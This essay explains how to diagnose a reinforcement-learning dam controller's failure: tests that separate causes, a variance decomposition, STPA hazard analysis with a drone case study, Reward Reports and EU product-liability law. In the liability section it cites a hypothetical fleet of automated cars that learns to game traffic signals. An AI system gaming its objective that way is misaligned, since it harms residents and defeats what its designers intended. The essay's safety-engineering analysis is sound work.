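Suppose the dam's controller has been in service for a year when it leaves users short of water one August. The cause could be the reward, the training run, the simulator or the river, and each needs a different fix. If the real gates respond more slowly than the simulated ones, a new reward won't help. If the firm deployed a controller from an unlucky training run, improving the simulator won't solve the problem.

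Before changing anything, the engineer should save the deployed policy, the version and settings of the training program, the sensor readings, and the inflow and demand records. The engineer also needs records of the releases the controller ordered and the releases the gates delivered. If these differ, a jammed gate or an operator's override may explain the shortage, and the policy may be sound.

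### Tests that separate the causes

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Score the run by the reward and by the owner's real goal | The controller beats the operators' old rule on the reward but not on the goal | The reward |
| Feed the recorded inflows and releases into the simulator | The calculated levels differ from the recorded ones | The simulator or a faulty measurement |
| Retrain with new seeds and replay the same trace | Most of the new policies cope | An unlucky training run |
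| Retrain with new seeds and replay the same trace | No policy copes, and neither does a planner who knows the whole trace | Too little water or too small a reservoir |
| Retrain with new seeds and replay the same trace | No policy copes, but the planner does | Something the runs share, such as the reward, the algorithm or the simulator |
| Run the deployed policy in a corrected simulator | It fails there but not in the original | The simulator |

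It takes almost no extra work to score the run twice, once by the reward and once by a measure of the goal. The second measure has to be independent of the reward, such as a count of days on which users went short of water. If the controller earns more reward than the operators' old rule but causes a worse shortage, the reward ranks the two in the wrong order. If the controller does worse on both measures, the reward does penalize the shortage, and the cause probably lies elsewhere. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly suggests tracking language model outputs that earn unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks.

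Checking each term of the reward separately can also help find the cause. *RF-Agent* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, advises that the algorithm can't optimize a term as written if it stays nearly constant throughout training. At the dam, a penalty for low water might stay at zero because no training trace was dry enough to trigger it. The penalty's formula could then be right, and the firm would need drier traces.

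The engineer can test the simulator and the policy separately, by replaying the recorded releases in the simulator and feeding the recorded sensor readings to the policy. If the policy orders different releases from those in the log, the dam was not running the program that the firm tested. Demand is harder to replay, because users may have adapted to the controller's releases.

The new training runs should use the original training traces, because if the engineer adds the August trace, an improvement could come from either the new data or the new seeds. If the planner succeeds where the new policies fail, the reason may be that the policies had no forecast. The operators' old rule is a fairer comparison than the planner because it had no forecast either.

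A corrected simulator might include the gates' measured delay. If the deployed policy fails only in that version, the engineer can retrain in it and see whether the new policy works. If the deployed policy works in both versions but failed at the dam, both may contain the same mistake, which is likely if the firm built them from the same survey.

Changing the reward does not conclusively test whether the old reward caused the failure. Suppose the engineer rewrites the reward, retrains, and gets a policy that copes with August. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* points out that the reward also influences which states the program explores, so the new reward may only have given the program more practice at low water levels. The engineer can check by scoring both policies with the old reward. If the new policy scores higher, the earlier training failed to find a policy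 that was better even by the old reward, so the fault lay at least partly in the learning process.

### Two seeds and two traces

Sometimes a failure has no single cause. Suppose the firm trains with two seeds, tests each policy on a wet trace and a dry one, and scores the results from 0 to 100.

| | Wet trace | Dry trace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Seed B | 88 | 30 | 59 |
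| Average | 89 | 55 | 72 |

A standard method called analysis of variance divides up the variation among the scores. The overall average is 72, and the squared distances of the four scores from it add up to:

18² + 8² + 16² + 42² = 2408

Each seed's average is 13 points from 72, so the seeds account for 4 × 13² = 676. Each trace's average is 17 points from 72, so the traces account for 4 × 17² = 1156. The remaining 576 is the *interaction*, which depends on the particular pairing of seed and trace.

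The traces account for 48% of the variation, the seeds for 28% and the interaction for 24%. Seed A scored 80 in the same weather, so the weather alone does not explain the failure, although a manager who saw only these percentages might blame it.

Starting from seed A on the wet trace, which scored 90, is more informative. Changing only the seed lowers the score by 2 points, and changing only the trace lowers it by 10. If these losses simply added up, seed B would score 78 on the dry trace. It scored 30, so 48 of the 60 lost points appear only when seed B is run on the dry trace. The interaction's share of the variation looks smaller than this because the score of 30 also lowers the averages for seed B and the dry trace.

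The firm has no single correct way to divide the 60 lost points between the two sources. If it changes the seed first, the seed accounts for 2 points and the trace for 58. If it changes the trace first, the seed accounts for 50 and the trace for 10.

The seed is endogenous and the inflow is exogenous, so the failure doesn't fit well in either column of a form that has only those two. If the firm records the failure as exogenous, it may prepare for more shortages when it could simply deploy seed A's policy. If the firm records the failure as endogenous, it may conclude that seed B produced a bad policy, although that policy would do almost as well as seed A's on a river that never ran dry.

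The labels "exogenous" and "endogenous" still apply to individual sources of uncertainty. A failure that needs two sources should have its own row in the sorting table, like the mixed vulnerabilities that Sharma and Pursiainen describe. The row should name both sources and an action that would prevent the combination, such as deploying seed A or training on more dry traces.

Testing one thing at a time can miss such a failure. If the firm tried both seeds on the wet trace and then tried only seed A on the dry one, it would see scores of 90, 88 and 80. The firm has to run every policy on every trace and look at the worst scores as well as the averages. Two seeds and two traces are far too few to show how common bad combinations are.

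The 2016 blackout in South Australia had a similar structure, though no learned controller was involved. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, extreme weather and reduced output from wind farms left the state's grid short of capacity. The system automatically tried to draw more power from neighboring Victoria, which overloaded the link between the two states. Cut off from Victoria, South Australia's grid failed completely. The grid's designers could influence this automatic response, though not the weather. According to the paper, unclear rules about how power companies should act in abnormal conditions also contributed.

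### Hazard analysis before deployment

Hazard analysis identifies dangerous combinations before they cause a failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whereas older methods focus on chains of broken parts. STPA suits learned controllers because a policy can cause an accident even when every part works as designed.

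After defining the losses and hazards, an analyst using STPA normally draws a diagram of the system's control structure. A neural network has no separate control functions to draw. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, therefore divide the task instead of the controller. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the limits that the system must respect.
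2. Divide the mission into phases.
3. Train the policy on the whole mission, then test it on each phase separately.
4. List the unsafe control actions in each phase. The controller might fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or act too weakly or for too long.
5. Vary conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays to find out when those actions occur.
6. Set operating limits or change the training, and repeat the analysis until the results are acceptable.

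In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A nearly full reservoir with closed gates could be a hazard, but a flood is not one because it is part of the environment. Defining hazards this way focuses the analysis on what the designer can influence, even when the danger comes from outside the system.

#### A drone in a forest

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly through a forest, stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver its package within 0.5 m of a target. They trained the drone's policy for 20 million steps and divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results are for the obstacle avoidance phase.

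With a single tree in the way, the drone always succeeded in still air and in a wind of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate was 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. According to the analysis, most failures came from avoidance maneuvers of the wrong strength. The analysis also showed that the drone sometimes came within 0.25 m of the tree even in still air, which can't be seen from the success rate alone.

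Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, including winds of up to 4.5 m/s. This seems too generous, because the policy broke its separation limit in still air and failed 5% of the tests at 4.5 m/s. If they flew 20 tests at that wind speed, as they did in still air, then one test failed, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 25% at 95% confidence.

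The reported tests vary the wind and the number of trees separately, so they don't include three trees in a 9 m/s wind, which could be worse than the results for either condition alone suggest. The case study also follows only one trained policy, and a policy trained with another seed might have handled the wind better. The paper doesn't report whether any controller could have coped at 18 m/s, so some failures may come from the drone's physical limits.

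The paper proposes adding stages of training with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. It leaves the results of this retraining to future work, so the case study shows that the method can find weaknesses but not that it can fix them.

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Experts must choose the phases by hand. The tests reveal correlations between conditions and failures but don't explain the network's decisions. The analysis can miss rare cases, takes a lot of computing, and depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

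For the dam, the firm could analyze normal operation, floods and droughts as separate phases. An unsafe action in a flood might be opening the gates too late. The firm could vary gate speed and flood size together to see when that happens. If the policy proves safe only up to a certain inflow, a backup controller could take over above that level.

### Reward Reports

Tests and hazard analysis never remove all the uncertainty, so the firm needs a record of what remains. Safety engineers often present their evidence in a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines this as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. If the environment changes, the argument may no longer hold.

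A *Reward Report* is a document that the designers of a learning system keep updating for this reason. It covers much more than the reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* proposed the format in 2022, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* sets out the template.

| Section | What the designers record | Possible entry for the dam |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system, when, and whom to contact | The firm, the owner and the start date |
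| Optimization intent | The goal, what the reward measures, what it omits, known ways to fail | Spills are in the reward; gate movements are not |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake, and how they can contest a decision | Farmers can ask the owner to review releases |
| Implementation | The reward, algorithm, data, assumptions and coding tricks | Weights, seeds and any clipping of the reward |
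| Evaluation | Test results, and how well they predict real behavior | Scores for every seed on every trace |
| System maintenance | Review dates, events that trigger an update, and a log of changes | A review every fall and after any shortage |

The designers set a schedule for reviewing the report and choose events that require an earlier update, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold or a group exercising its right to demand an audit. The changelog records each update, the reason for it and any lessons learned. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* calls the changelog the key difference between reward reports and other documentation, such as *model cards*, which describe a trained model at one point in time.

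After the dry-trace failure, for example, the firm would log that it had replaced seed B's policy with seed A's. It should also log what it still doesn't know, such as how seed A's policy would behave in a drought worse than any on record. The template has a prompt for changes that the designers have left outside the system, where the firm can record changes in the river and the farmers. It has no separate field for who can influence each uncertainty, so the firm should attach its sorting table.

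A report like this is more useful than a checklist with a single score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short program that checks a project for 12 items, such as at least five seeds, stress tests and a list of failure cases, and averages the answers. The items are sensible, but because they are averaged, a project with no stress tests could score 92%.

#### Use since 2022

Most of the visible use of Reward Reports comes from the people who proposed them. They wrote example reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 (with the chatbot's designers), the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic project Flow. The project's *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* website links to a public template, and the organizers planned a conference workshop where researchers could try out and criticize the format. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL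 documentation*, part of an online course, also teaches the format, but one of its creators wrote that page.

Other forms of documentation are much more widely used than Reward Reports. Rubinlake's *Model Cards and Datasheets* notes that Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, displays a model card for every model repository. The EU's AI Act also calls for datasheets on training data, where relevant, in the technical documentation of high-risk systems. There is little public sign that companies keep Reward Reports for their deployed systems. Hugging Face observes that many of the most influential systems belong to private companies, which leaves the public to document them. But outsiders can't fill in most of a Reward Report's implementation section.

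According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023), Reward Reports, which Gilbert helped create, also fall short of tracking a system's performance on key measures over time. The paper suggests adding standard measures and a way to sort user feedback. Tracking performance is easier at a dam than for a chatbot, because the firm can log water levels, releases and shortages automatically.

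The paper also warns that documentation can end up justifying a project instead of informing decisions about it. This often happened with environmental impact statements for large projects in the United States, and it could happen with Reward Reports if nobody outside the firm has the power to act on them.

### Should influence settle responsibility?

Much of the damage was avoidable, even though the drought was exogenous. The firm couldn't influence the rain, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for events they couldn't change. But the firm chose which policy to deploy, it had dry traces to test on, and seed A would have scored 80.

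The more important question, then, is whether the firm could have foreseen the drought and limited the harm at a reasonable cost. A common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a dry year comes once in ten years, and seed B's policy would then cause $500,000 more damage than seed A's. The expected extra harm is $50,000 a year, and replaying a dry trace costs almost nothing, so skipping that test would be careless. For a drought expected once in 10,000 years, the same damage would average $50 a year, which would not justify an expensive precaution. The calculation is less persuasive when lives are at risk, and nobody knows the probability of such a rare drought with much confidence.

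*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* contrasts negligence with *strict liability*, under which a producer pays for the harm its product causes even if the producer took reasonable care. Strict liability gives firms a reason to look for dangers nobody has noticed yet. It also makes them pay for some failures that no reasonable test would have found, which could deter small firms from building useful controllers.

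The paper also describes a "sliding scale" of foreseeability, on which a producer carries more of the burden when it has recorded its reasoning explicitly. In its example, a fleet of automated cars learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighborhood. The designers might be at fault if they failed to document this behavior. If they did, the fault might lie with city planners who allowed the fleet anyway, or with fleet managers who hid the documents. Responsibility here depends on both what each party knew and what it could change.

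One objection is that such a rule punishes honest records. A firm that writes "may fail in a dry year" creates evidence against itself, so its lawyers might prefer to leave the warning out. The rule works only if keeping poor records also puts the firm at risk.

#### The law in Europe in late 2026

Poor records are riskier under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive on defective products. The new directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring their laws into line, and the rules cover products placed on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024).

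According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, the new rules give claimants access to evidence and allow courts to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the defendant shows otherwise. A firm with a complete set of tests would rebut such a presumption more easily than one that kept no records.

Liability under the directive still depends partly on what the manufacturer can influence. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* lists an exemption for defects that arise after the product reaches the market. The exemption doesn't apply if the defect came from something within the manufacturer's control, such as a software update or the lack of one. The dam firm might therefore remain liable if it installed a retrained policy that caused the harm.

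Another exemption covers defects that could not have been discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Member states can differ on this defense, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary has adopted it. The defense would be hard to use for seed B's policy, because anyone with a dry trace could have found the weakness. It would be stronger for a kind of failure that no available method could detect.

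ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive will make a company selling an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Farmers who lost income in a shortage would probably have to rely on a contract or a negligence claim. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists national laws as finished only in Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, with drafts in twelve other states.

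The AI Act regulates how firms prepare. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in essential services such as water supply. The duties for such systems include documentation, human oversight, incident reporting and monitoring after sale. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline for these systems to December 2, 2027.

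European politicians disagree about whether these laws are enough. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate where Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which are not yet in force. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate also covers harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

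The charger comparison fits a policy that fails in ordinary conditions better than one that fails only in a severe drought. But Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because rules about preparation and oversight don't by themselves determine who compensates the victims.

#### Agreeing on responsibility in advance

A firm might try to pass the risk to the owner by stating operating limits. This can be reasonable for a delivery drone, since an operator who knows it is safe only in winds below 4.5 m/s can ground it in stronger winds. But a dam can't stop operating when a drought begins. An operating limit should therefore shift responsibility to the owner only if the owner can tell when the system is about to cross it and has a safe alternative, such as a backup rule.

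Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish human overseers who must approve an action before it happens from those who only watch and can step in. An operator who approves each release seems to share responsibility for it. But they also warn that a stream of alerts can overwhelm people, and an operator who has seconds to judge each release has little real influence over it.

A regulator could settle much of this beforehand by setting a standard. Dam engineers design spillways to pass a flood of a specified size, although they have no influence over floods. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* expresses the hope that designers of safety-critical algorithms will come to resemble civil engineers, with public certification of their skills. For a learned controller, a standard could specify the droughts and floods it must handle in testing. The firm would answer for failures within that range, while the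 owner or the public would bear the risk of more extreme events. Someone would still have to choose the range, and a firm that met the standard might have little reason to look for weaknesses beyond it.

An organization can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code that requires providers of general-purpose AI to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The firm and the owner could borrow this idea, though the code isn't written for dams. For the row "weak policy in a dry year", an engineer at the firm could own the risk, the dam's operators could monitor the inflow, a manager could oversee both, and an outside reviewer could check the tests. The Reward Report should list all four names and the date of the next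 review.
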